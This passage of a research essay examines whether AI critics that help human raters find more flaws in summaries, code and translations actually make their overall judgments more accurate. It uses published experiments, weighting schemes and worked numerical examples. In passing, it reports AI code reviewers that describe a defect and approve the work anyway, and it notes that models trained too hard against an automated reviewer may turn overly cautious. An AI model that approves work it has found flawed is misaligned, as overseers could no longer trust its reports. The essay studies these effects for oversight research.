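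Some weights are chosen for statistical convenience. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors in ten translations of the same news texts for each of two language pairs. They dropped the "critical" severity level because they expected people to disagree about where it begins. With a minor error weighted at 1, they tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell translations apart. This is a sensible way to rank translation systems, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses the same weights for comics.

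Weighting can change results a lot. In the English-to-German translations, punctuation accounted for about 20% of errors but less than 2% of penalty points, because Freitag and colleagues gave a minor punctuation error a weight of only 0.1. In the Chinese-to-English translations, one of the two human translations had more penalty points for minor errors than any of the other nine translations. It still ranked second overall because it had far fewer major errors than the machine translations.

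A weighted sum also depends on who grades. The six translators who marked the German texts had similar workloads, but the strictest gave 45% more penalty points than the most lenient. In a study of critics, a few strict raters in one group could make assistance appear to have an effect.

The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of flaws. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who found that it doesn't. The buyer's evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation and would want to fail a seven-page sample for three or four, although a proportional rule would allow six. With minor flaws, the total seems more likely to overstate the harm. Under the default weights, 25 small complaints about a summary equal one critical error, even if a reader would hardly notice most of them. Freitag and colleagues limited this effect by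 letting raters mark at most five errors per segment, usually a sentence, and asking them to choose the most severe.

### Letting the worst flaw decide

According to Lommel and colleagues, many translation quality systems automatically fail a text that has one critical error. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI models' medical answers, applies a similar rule. It scores seven kinds of harm and classifies an answer as critical if any one score is at least 0.4. It also has a weighted sum of the scores, but only as a summary that does not affect the verdict. The rule makes sense for medical advice because a dangerous dose can harm a patient even if the rest of the answer is excellent.

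Some systems combine the two approaches. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) scores how faithfully a simulated patient in a mental health interview sticks to a written profile. One of its scales starts at 5 points and subtracts 0.8 for a turn with a minor violation, 1.6 for a material one and 2.5 for a severe one. A single severe violation would leave 2.5 points, but a cap then lowers the score to 2. The Directorate-General for Translation gets a similar effect from its weights alone. In a sample of 1,500 characters, one critical error with a type weight of 1 costs

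100 × 1,500 / 1,500 = 100 points,

which reduces the mark to zero.

Under a worst-flaw rule, one false flaw can decide the verdict if it looks serious enough, and a longer list of critiques gives more chances for this mistake. Suppose a critic shows a rater eight critiques of a perfect summary, and each has an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm that the rater accepts as critical. The rater would then reject the summary 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). *PsyInterviewee* reduces this risk by penalising only violations that a separate check has confirmed.

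### How the weights can reverse a result

In an invented example, an unassisted group and an assisted group review the same ten summaries. Two of the summaries have a critical flaw, and every flaw either group reports is real.

| | Unassisted group | Assisted group |
|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws | 10 | 22 |
| Major flaws | 4 | 8 |
| Critical flaws | 2 | 1 |
| Plain count | 16 | 31 |
| Weighted 1, 5, 25 (MQM defaults) | 80 | 87 |
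| Weighted 1, 3, 30 (Directorate-General for Translation) | 82 | 76 |
| Summaries rejected for a critical flaw | 2 | 1 |

The assisted group found 94% more flaws. Its weighted total was 9% higher with the MQM defaults but 7% lower with the Directorate-General's weights. Under the worst-flaw rule, it did half as well, because it let through one of the two summaries that should have been rejected.

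The two weighted sums disagree because they use different weights for the same flaws. The assisted group's four additional major flaws add 20 points under the MQM defaults and 12 under the Directorate-General's weights, while the critical flaw it missed would have added 25 and 30, respectively. If each severity level counted twice as much as the one below it, as on the Saunders scale, the assisted group would be 48% ahead.

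An editor who wants to improve the summaries would probably prefer the assisted group's longer list of flaws, while one who only has to stop dangerous summaries should care most about the critical flaw that group missed. But the comparison on critical flaws rests on a single summary, so a real study would need many more of them to support a conclusion.

### The code-review experiment

A similar difference between counting and weighing appeared in an experiment with programmers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs, such as a maze generator and a stopwatch. The researchers had planted 48 flaws across twelve versions of these programs. Some were bugs, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead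 of 16. Most, such as duplicated code, made the code harder to maintain or less efficient without breaking it.

The reviews fell into three conditions of 24 each, covering the same programs:

- Some developers reviewed the program alone.
- Others started from a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked for "a detailed code review" in a one-sentence prompt.
- A third set started from a review that listed every planted flaw and nothing else. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatically generated.

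Developers who received a review could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. The complete review simulated a future critic that finds every important flaw, so the researchers could see whether people would trust and use it.

| Per review | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied flaws kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
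| All flaws reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted flaws found in a typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers reported 53% more flaws with GPT-4's review than alone, which is close to OpenAI's figure for summaries. As in OpenAI's experiment, most of the reported flaws came from the critic. Developers added only about 4.7 flaws of their own (11.8 minus 7.1), compared with 7.7 when they worked alone.

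But the median share of planted flaws found was 50% in both conditions. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of these flaws on average, so developers given the reviews added few more. If they had kept that 42% and found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied reviews biased how developers searched.

That is plausible, but the numbers for planted flaws don't prove it. GPT-4 may have caught mostly flaws that developers would have found anyway. In that case, developers could have searched as carefully as before and still ended up at about 50%.

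The result is also imprecise. The paper's statistical model estimates that GPT-4's reviews had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted flaw but, judging from the standard error, an effect that halved or doubled those odds would also be roughly compatible with the data. If the chance of finding a flaw was 50% without the reviews, it could be anywhere from about 33% to 67% with them. The study therefore can't rule out an improvement almost as large as the 18 points that Saunders and colleagues found for misleading summaries. Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may have been too small.

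### Fewer places in the code

The locations of developers' comments are better evidence that they searched differently. The 24 reviews by developers working alone together covered 484 distinct lines of code. The 24 that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371, or 23% fewer, and those that started from the complete review covered 407. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, so the totals differed because assisted developers more often commented on the same lines as one another.

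In the Java number-conversion program, three developers who worked alone reported eight flaws in places that only one of them had commented on. Three developers who started from GPT-4's review reported only three such flaws.

Counting lines is a rough substitute for counting flaws, since one comment can cover a single character or a long function. An assisted developer might also find a new flaw in a line that GPT-4 had already commented on. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier example, in which three raters who shared a critic's list each reported more flaws but together found fewer distinct ones.

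### What the complete review showed

Developers who received the complete review kept essentially all of its comments and usually reported every planted flaw, while most other developers missed some. This suggests the developers with the complete review had little trouble recognising these flaws once someone pointed them out. GPT-4's help was probably limited mainly because it left out more than half of the planted flaws, rather than because developers rejected its good comments.

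The complete review contained no mistakes, so it doesn't show whether developers would have caught a critic's mistakes. A developer who trusted every comment would have done as well as one who checked them all. Reviews with this help took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes without help, which suggests that many developers did check, although the differences in time were not statistically significant. Neither kind of help clearly affected how confident developers were in their reviews.

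Developers who had a perfect list of the planted flaws still reported about 5.6 others. Whether these were worth reporting depends on how severe they were.

### How severe were the additional flaws?

To find out whether the additional flaws mattered, Tufano and colleagues asked two experienced developers from outside the study to grade flaws from 1 to 3. A grade of 1 meant the code could be approved without fixing the flaw, and 3 meant the flaw should block approval. The average was 2.2 for the planted flaws, 1.8 for other flaws developers found alone, and 1.6 for other flaws GPT-4 found.

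In one of its less useful comments, GPT-4 praised a method's logic and then suggested adding an explanation for each condition. Both judges gave the comment a low grade because the code was easy to understand without the explanations.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reviews helped developers report more low-severity flaws but not more high-severity ones. The planted flaws were significantly more severe than the additional ones. But there is only weak evidence that GPT-4's additional flaws were less severe than those developers found themselves, because the paper reports no significance test for the difference in severity between 1.8 and 1.6.

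The grades were also noisy. The judges' weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2, was only 0.315. They disagreed by two levels in only 5% of cases, so most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. On a three-level scale, such differences can easily move an average by a few tenths.

"High-severity" is also a loose description of the planted flaws, which included inefficient ways of building text as well as serious bugs. Their average severity of 2.2 is much closer to the middle of the scale than to the top. The result for planted flaws excluded any serious bugs that developers found but nobody had planted.

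The grades can also serve as weights in a rough calculation. Programs had four planted flaws on average, so suppose developers found two of them in both conditions. The total severity for a developer working alone is then

2 × 2.2 + 5.7 × 1.8 ≈ 14.7.

If all the other flaws reported with GPT-4's help had an average severity of 1.6, the total with help is

2 × 2.2 + 9.8 × 1.6 ≈ 20.1.

With these weights, the gain is about 37%, compared with 53% for the plain count. It remains fairly large because a flaw that should block approval counts only three times as much as one the programmer can ignore. If the ratio were 25 or 30, a few serious bugs could decide the result, and the averages don't show how many of those each group found.

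### Stronger critics since 2024

Newer critics are much better than GPT-4 at finding serious flaws. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested critics on 1,000 code changes from public software projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The critics ranked their own comments by severity, and only the top five counted. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Results were up to 25.5% lower on code from private company projects.

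Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they had noticed only afterwards. The second figure is more relevant to assistance because a critic helps most when it catches a serious flaw that a person would miss. However, this test measures only recall, so the critic's other comments could have been nitpicks or false flaws.

Newer critics also seem to do better on severe flaws than on milder ones. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a critic based on GPT-5.2 detected 45.8% of high-severity defects in code but 27.0% of medium-severity ones. GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap, while two open-weight models showed no clear difference. Yang and colleagues likewise found that critics did worse on less severe bugs. Severe bugs may be easier to notice, in which case people would also find more of them without help.

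Critics can also find serious flaws in research papers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had reported an error in a paper's code. The scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to look for it, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

In two studies, programmers acted on a smaller share of AI comments than of human comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions and 16.6% of suggestions by AI agents. If programmers ignore mainly trivial comments, these figures suggest that many AI comments are minor. But programmers may also feel obliged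 to answer a colleague, or stop reading comments from a tool that makes too many, so adoption is a poor measure of severity.

Checking the comments' content directly is more informative. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the improvements that the human reviewers had suggested, but it raised many other points, about 40% of which concerned meaningful problems. A rater with such a critic could gain many useful comments but would have to sort through a larger number of less useful ones.

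None of these studies measured whether people with a newer critic find more serious flaws than people without one. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) observed ten developers reviewing code with a critic, but they studied the developers' preferences, not the flaws they found. One version of the tool commented only when asked, partly to avoid distracting developers from the rest of the code. Developers generally preferred the version that offered its review at the start, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. In the 2026 FactReview study, people found 68% more issues with help, but the count gave every issue equal weight.

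Yang and colleagues still cite the 2024 experiment as the controlled evidence on how AI reviews affect human reviewers. In its complete-review condition, developers readily accepted the serious flaws that the review listed, which gives some reason to expect a better result today. If a critic listed most of the serious flaws, assisted developers would probably find more of them than developers working alone, even if they searched the rest of the code less carefully.

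## Why can more flaws found leave the overall judgment no more accurate?

Finding another flaw helps only if it moves the overall judgment in the right direction. Many flaws don't change the judgment, and some real ones move it the wrong way. A critic's list can also change which parts of an answer a rater reads, and a count of flaws doesn't measure that effect.

### One flaw may already have settled the verdict

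Suppose a summary of a medicine leaflet gives ten times the correct dose. An unassisted rater spots this and rejects the summary. An assisted rater spots it too, and also accepts the critic's points that the summary omits two side effects and misspells the drug's name. The assisted rater has found four real flaws instead of one, but both raters reject the summary.

For an accept-or-reject decision, additional flaws matter only in answers the rater would otherwise have accepted. In a side analysis by Saunders and colleagues, people saw eight critiques of an answer, and only the most severe valid one counted towards the judgment. This worked better for picking good answers than showing people only the critique that the model had selected as most helpful. Since the number of flaws made no difference under this rule, the longer list presumably helped because it was more likely to include a decisive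 flaw.

Redundant flaws probably account for little of OpenAI's 50% increase in flaws found, because almost all of the increase came from raters finding flaws in more summaries. But a flaw may be too minor to change the overall judgment of a summary, even if it is the only one.

### Good answers can lose marks

Suppose a summary deserves 6 out of 7. An unassisted rater reports one small omission and gives the summary a 6. An assisted rater reports the same omission, three equally small ones and a false flaw, and gives the summary a 4. The count of valid flaws has risen from 1 to 4, but the rating is now two points too low. A later check would remove the false flaw from the count, but it wouldn't remove the small omissions or correct the rating.

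Finding more flaws can easily fail to make ratings of good answers more accurate, because critics almost always criticise something. OpenAI's critic had to criticise even perfect summaries, and the models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) always produced some criticism when asked to review a claim. The rating scale can make this worse. In OpenAI's experiment, a 7 meant a perfect answer, so a rater who accepted even one minor criticism had a reason to give a lower rating. Assisted raters gave lower ratings than unassisted raters, but without an independent measure of quality, nobody can tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

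Trębacz and colleagues argue that some correct comments on code do more harm than good, such as a comment about a typo in a personal research notebook.

### Choosing between two answers

When a rater chooses between two answers, only the difference in their quality matters. Suppose answer A names the wrong person and answer B has no serious flaw, so the rater prefers B. A critic then points out two small omissions in each answer. The rater reports four more flaws but still prefers B.

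Uneven lists of flaws can do more damage. Suppose A is short and has one serious mistake, while B is long and accurate but receives four trivial comments because it contains many details. A rater who goes by the number of flaws will now choose A.

Trivial comments can mislead even if neither answer attracts more of them on average. Suppose each answer independently gets zero, one, two or three trivial comments, all equally likely, and the worse answer also has a serious flaw. A rater who picks the answer with fewer flaws, and tosses a coin if the numbers are equal, will pick the better answer only 72% of the time. Without the trivial comments, the rater would always be right. In this example, counting the serious flaw as five trivial ones would also make the rater always right, because no answer gets more than three trivial comments.

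### Raters may search less elsewhere

Suppose unassisted raters notice 60% of serious mistakes. A critic lists half of these mistakes, and assisted raters accept every one it lists. They have to find the other half themselves. If *L* is the share that the critic lists and *r* is the share of unlisted mistakes that raters still find, then

share caught = *L* + (1 − *L*) × *r*.

If raters search as carefully as before, they will catch the half of the mistakes that the critic lists and 60% of the rest, or 80% in total. But if they mostly work through the list and find only 10% of the unlisted mistakes, they will catch 55%, less than the 60% they caught without help. They must find 20% of the unlisted mistakes to do as well as they did without help. In all these cases, the total number of flaws they report could rise, because the critic also lists minor ones.

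An AI's list of flaws can draw reviewers' attention away from flaws it missed. Developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues tended to comment on the places that GPT-4's review had listed. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe laboratory searches of mammograms in which people missed more cancers when software marked the wrong spot than when they had no software. An empty list could also lead reviewers to miss flaws, because, as Trębacz and colleagues warn, teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

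### A list of flaws leaves out strengths

Suppose two answers explain the same tax rule. One includes a worked example that makes the rule much easier to understand but contains a minor wrong figure. The other has no example and no mistakes. A critic will list the wrong figure but is unlikely to list the missing example as a flaw. A rater who relies on the critic's lists may therefore choose the less useful answer.

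Training a model on such choices could teach it to leave out helpful details that might contain mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues mention the related risk that a model trained too hard to satisfy an automated reviewer may become overly cautious.

Written comments don't fully determine a verdict. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI read four human critiques and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI may have misread the critiques, but the reviewers may also have based their ratings on things they didn't write down.

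### Raters may notice a flaw and keep their rating

Suppose a rater reads a summary, gives it a 5, and then sees a critique saying that the summary names the wrong winner of a lawsuit. The rater checks the source and adds the flaw to the list, which raises the count of serious flaws, but leaves the rating at 5. The rater may have formed an overall impression early on, or may find it easier to click a button than to reconsider the rating.

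AI reviewers can also describe a defect and approve the work anyway. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review code changes, some of which passed a benchmark's tests but were wrong by a stricter standard. In 111 of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong change, the model's comments described the defect. Many of the stricter tests seemed to check for more than the task required, so some of these defects may not have justified rejecting the change.

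### More flaws found, fewer correct verdicts

A larger example shows how a study could report real progress in finding flaws while verdicts get worse. Suppose raters review 100 answers, of which 40 have one serious flaw each and 60 are sound. Raters reject an answer if they think they have found a serious flaw.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected (of 40) | 24 | 32 |
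| Sound answers rejected (of 60) | 6 | 18 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 50 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 80% | 64% |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 78 | 74 |

If raters report one flaw for each answer they reject, and the flaw they report in a flawed answer is the real one, the reported count rises by 67% and the valid count by 33%. Accuracy still falls from 78% to 74%, because

change in accuracy = (additional flawed answers rejected − additional sound answers rejected) / all answers,

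which is (8 − 12) / 100, or a loss of 4 percentage points. The valid count includes the 8 additional flawed answers but not the 12 additional sound ones. Checking every reported flaw therefore doesn't solve the problem if the study then publishes only the number that passed.

### When the assisted group comes out ahead

In this example, help raises the rejection rate by 20 points among flawed answers (from 60% to 80%) and by 20 points among sound ones (from 10% to 30%). Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which kind of answer is more common. If *p* is the share of answers with a serious flaw, then

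unassisted accuracy = 0.6 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*)

assisted accuracy = 0.8 × *p* + 0.7 × (1 − *p*).

The two are equal when half of the answers are flawed, and the assisted group is more accurate when more than half are.

Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. With 40 flawed answers, the assisted group accepts 8 fewer flawed answers and rejects 12 more sound ones. The help is then worthwhile if accepting a flawed answer is more than 12 / 8 = 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The last column of the table gives this break-even ratio for other shares of flawed answers.

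| Share of answers with a serious flaw | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 70.5% | 19 |
| 10% | 87% | 71% | 9 |
| 40% | 78% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| 70% | 69% | 77% | 0.4 |

If 5% of summaries are flawed and an editor loses an hour for each sound one rejected, this help is worthwhile only if the editor loses more than 19 hours for each flawed one published.

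The share of flawed work similarly affects results from Shen and colleagues. When they raised the effort setting of Claude Haiku 5.5 from low to medium, it rejected 8 more of the 55 wrong code changes and 5 more of the 35 correct ones, and its accuracy on this sample rose from 50% to 53%. But most of the changes in the sample were wrong, whereas the researchers put the share at 16.7% among all changes to the same software that had passed the ordinary tests. At that share, the same error rates would lower accuracy from 82% to 73%.

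Medical screening shows why the consequences of each kind of error matter. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious spots. With the marks, they identified cancer in 248 of the 589 readings where it was present, up from 190, and recalled women without cancer in 405 of 1,691 readings, up from 287. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 67%, but many people would accept two additional false recalls to find one additional cancer. If only 1% of the women had cancer, however, the same rates would mean about 70 additional false recalls for each additional cancer found.

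### Better judgment or a lower bar?

Raters can catch more flawed answers because they have become better at telling flawed from sound ones, or because they now reject answers on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, measures the two separately. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the two kinds of answer apart. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before rejecting. If *H* is the share of flawed answers rejected and *F* the share of sound answers rejected, then

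sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower criterion means that less evidence is enough.

In the example with 100 answers, sensitivity falls slightly with help, from 1.53 to 1.37, while the criterion falls from 0.51 to −0.16. This means the assisted raters catch more flawed answers because they have become stricter. If the theory's assumptions hold, unassisted raters strict enough to reject 30% of the sound answers would have caught about 84% of the flawed ones, compared with 80% for the assisted raters, so telling raters to be stricter would have worked at least as well as giving them the critic.

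This can happen outside invented examples. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested 290 people on word puzzles and found that AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required, without significantly changing their accuracy or sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in some AI judges, which rejected more correct work when it came with a detailed account of how another AI had supposedly checked it.

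### When finding more flaws should improve verdicts

Assistance probably improves verdicts when serious flaws are rare but easy to confirm. Suppose 5 of 100 summaries have a serious flaw, such as naming the mother instead of the father, that a rater can check in seconds once it is pointed out. Unassisted raters reject 1 of these 5 and 2 of the 95 sound summaries. Assisted raters reject 4 of the 5 but still only 2 of the 95, because they catch the critic's mistakes by quickly checking the source. Accuracy rises from 94% to 97%, and raters accept 1 flawed summary instead of 4.

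Each flawed summary here has only one serious flaw, so finding it isn't redundant, and a rater who confirms a flaw that serious will probably act on it. But the argument that accuracy will improve depends on raters being able to check reported flaws easily. If the help also led raters to reject three more of the 95 sound summaries, accuracy would be no better than before.

Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. Critiques in the study by McAleese and colleagues led people to give lower ratings to some of the "flawless" answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers gained more accuracy by following correct AI advice than they lost by following wrong advice.

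A list of flaws can also help with repairs, regardless of its effect on the verdict. In the medicine leaflet case, three of the four flaws made no difference to the decision, but an editor who wants to publish a corrected summary needs to know about all four. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments.

The quality of critiques still matters when they are used for repairs, because a writer who "corrects" a false flaw may introduce a real one. When Saunders and colleagues had a model revise its own summaries, critiques seemed to improve the revisions only if the model first picked the best of several critiques. Even then, writing several revisions without critiques and choosing the best may have worked better.

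### When the count is a good stand-in

The number of additional valid flaws is a good guide to how much accuracy improves under five conditions:

- Each counted flaw is serious enough to justify a different verdict by itself.
- The study counts at most one such flaw per answer, so that ten flaws in one bad answer don't look like ten better verdicts.
- Assisted raters reject no more sound answers than unassisted raters do.
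- Raters change their verdict when they confirm a serious flaw.
- The right verdict depends on whether the answer has a serious flaw, and not on how its strengths compare with those of another answer.

If all five conditions hold, the change in accuracy equals the number of additional valid flaws divided by the number of answers. Raters who search less carefully elsewhere can still miss serious flaws, but that would also lower the count, because it includes only flaws that matter to the verdict.

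Looking for bugs that make a short program fail its tests can come close to meeting these conditions, as long as the researchers include working programs. OpenAI's summary experiment was much further from meeting them, because raters could report several minor flaws per summary and gave a score from 1 to 7, a scale on which no single flaw separates right from wrong.

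## What happened when studies measured the overall judgment too?

Studies that measured both the number of flaws found and the overall judgment had mixed results. Translation raters who started from an AI's list of suspected errors marked more than three times as many errors, but on one test their overall scores distinguished intact translations from damaged ones less well. Law students who had AI help with court files reported fewer problems but gave more accurate verdicts. Other studies measured only one of these outcomes, or collected overall judgments without knowing which were right.

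### Lower ratings of summaries

In the 2022 experiment behind the 50% figure, AI help raised the share of model-written summaries that raters criticised from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 on the 1-to-7 scale. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that the additional critiques had changed how good the summaries seemed to raters.

The lower ratings may or may not have been more accurate. In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues write that help produced better labels of which answers have flaws. For the model-written summaries, this is true only if the additional 24% of summaries that drew criticism actually had flaws. In a separate task, contractors who only had to say whether a summary had any flaw said yes for a little under 70% of the best model's summaries, between the two groups' figures of 54% and 78%. This is weak evidence because the task probably used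 shorter passages, and the contractors could have been wrong too.

If the 0.7-point fall in ratings had come only from the additional 24% of summaries, those summaries would have lost about 2.9 points on average (0.7 divided by 0.24). That seems too large a drop, since the largest increase was in minor flaws. Assisted raters were probably also harsher on summaries that would have drawn criticism without assistance, either because they learned of a worse flaw or because a list of eight complaints makes any summary look bad.

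The misleading summaries could be used to tell these explanations apart. For each question, the same contractor wrote an honest summary and a misleading one. Better judgment should widen the gap between the two summaries' ratings, while general harshness would lower both. The released data include the ratings, so other researchers could check this.

### Picking the better of two answers

Before settling on counting flaws, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure accuracy. Raters compared answers, with or without critiques to help them, and the researchers checked each rater's choice against the combined judgment of five unassisted raters. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly. Critiques written by the model brought small improvements that could have been due to chance. Raters made the comparisons faster with help, but detecting any effect on accuracy took far more work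 and labelling than the researchers had expected, so they dropped the task.

Combining five raters' judgments corrects for one person's mistake, but not for a flaw that most people overlook. If a critique reveals such a flaw and the assisted rater then picks the better answer, this test marks the rater wrong. It therefore undervalues the kind of help that critics should provide. Still, human critiques passed the same test, so the test can't fully explain the model's weak result.

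Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran a comparison in which the right answer was more certain. They collected pairs of programs that ChatGPT had written for competition problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors saw one critique of each program and had 20 minutes to decide which program worked. The gain from the critiques was small and not statistically significant, and McAleese and colleagues describe the results as broadly negative.

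The researchers suspect that this result came from how they found the programs. People can easily tell a working program from a broken one when the problem is easy, so the researchers needed hard problems, which ChatGPT solved only after many attempts. The critic had only one attempt at each critique. If a model solves a problem once in 50 tries, a critic of similar ability will seldom understand the problem well enough to explain, in one try, why a particular program fails.

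The contractors also had little chance to check what the critic wrote because, unlike in the main CriticGPT study, they couldn't run the programs. The critic was an early version, without the search procedure that made later critiques longer and more thorough. The result is poor evidence about today's much stronger critics, but the same difficulty could return whenever people need help with answers near the limit of the critic's ability.

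### A second look at "flawless" answers

One result in the same paper seems to favour critics. People who reviewed "flawless" answers with a critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% in a repeat rating without critiques.

Part of this gap arises because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. How large a part depends on how many it flagged. Let *f* be the share of "flawless" answers that the critic flagged. If the critic flagged every answer that an unassisted second rater would have marked down, then such a rater would have marked down

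6% / *f*

of the flagged answers. If *f* was 25%, this comes to 24%, and the critiques added nothing beyond choosing which answers to look at again. If *f* was 50%, it comes to 12%, and critiques doubled the rate. Only if the critic flagged answers no better than at random would the unassisted rate be 6% and the increase fourfold. McAleese and colleagues don't give *f*, so the effect on raters could be anywhere in this range, or even negative if *f* was below 25%.

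A critic that only picks out which answers need review would still be useful, because people wouldn't have to reread everything. McAleese and colleagues also found that starting with the answers whose critiques their reward model scored highest caught more problems and led to fewer false flaws. Most of the answers were not about code, although the critic was trained on critiques of code.

Reviewers evidently didn't accept everything they read, because in 76% of cases they reported no problem that substantially lowered the rating. In the other 24%, no independent check confirmed their judgment. As with the summaries, critiques came with lower ratings, but it is unclear whether the lower ratings were right.

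### Do marked errors add up to a good score?

Translation researchers often have the same person list errors and give an overall score, so they can test how well the errors predict the score. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), raters marked each error in a translation as minor or major, then scored the whole segment from 0 to 100. The study used 207 segments from each of 12 machine translation systems and one human translator, all translating the same English texts into German.

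The researchers scored each segment in two ways, once with the rater's overall score and once by ignoring that score and subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. They compared both with scores from an earlier evaluation by experts, who had marked many more errors (3.37 per segment). They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods put the segments in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

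| | First group (8 bilingual speakers) | Second group (10 translators) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Average overall score | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Agreement with experts, using the overall score | 0.227 | 0.250 |
| Agreement with experts, using marked errors only | 0.170 | 0.236 |

In both groups, the overall score agreed better with the experts than the marked errors did, even though the experts' scores were also calculated from marked errors, which should have favoured that method. The gap was smaller in the group that marked more errors, so a count may be a better guide to quality when raters search more thoroughly. However, agreement with the experts was low in all four cases.

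The translators marked more than twice as many errors as the bilingual speakers but gave the same translations higher scores, which shows that counts and scores can be only loosely connected.

One reason for the difference is that raters can mark a single mistake twice. The German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb that means typing something in. Correcting that verb also requires changing its auxiliary, so the rater marked both words, and a formula subtracts points for each. The rater's overall score for the sentence was 70%.

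Raters also take account of flaws they don't mark. As a test of attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and showed raters both versions. The first group marked the damage only 56% of the time, but gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. So in at least 30% of cases, raters gave the damaged version a lower score without marking the damage. A count of marked flaws would have missed all of these differences, though some of them will be due to chance.

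Looking for errors first may also improve the overall score. In an earlier evaluation of the same translations, raters gave scores without marking errors, and their agreement with the experts was 0.209, slightly below that of both groups here. But that evaluation used different raters and conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### More than three times as many errors with AI help

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) repeated this procedure in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, but first had a program based on GPT-4 mark suspected errors in each translation. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks and gave the overall score themselves. The comparison group was the bilingual speakers from the previous study.

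| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average overall score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Agreement between raters on the overall score | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Agreement with the expert reference | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Planted damage marked | 56% | 71% |
| Intact version scored above damaged version | 86% | 76% |

The AI help was very successful as measured by the error count. With it, raters marked 3.6 times as many errors in slightly less time. Most of the increase came from the program, which had marked 1.51 errors per segment before any person saw the translation. Many of the additional errors may have been real, since the experts had marked twice as many again, but the researchers did not have each of them checked.

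The overall scores changed much less than the number of flaws found, and the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Assisted raters' scores agreed somewhat better with the experts' scores. But the experts' scores depended on how many errors they had marked, and the GPT-4 program looked for the same kinds of error, so its marks may have led raters to score the way the experts did.

The last two rows are the closest thing here to a direct test of whether finding flaws improves judgment. The researchers had again replaced part of some translations with random words, and they deliberately left this damage out of the program's marks. Assisted raters marked the damage more often than unassisted raters, so they were clearly still reading the text. Yet they scored the intact version above the damaged one less often than unassisted raters did.

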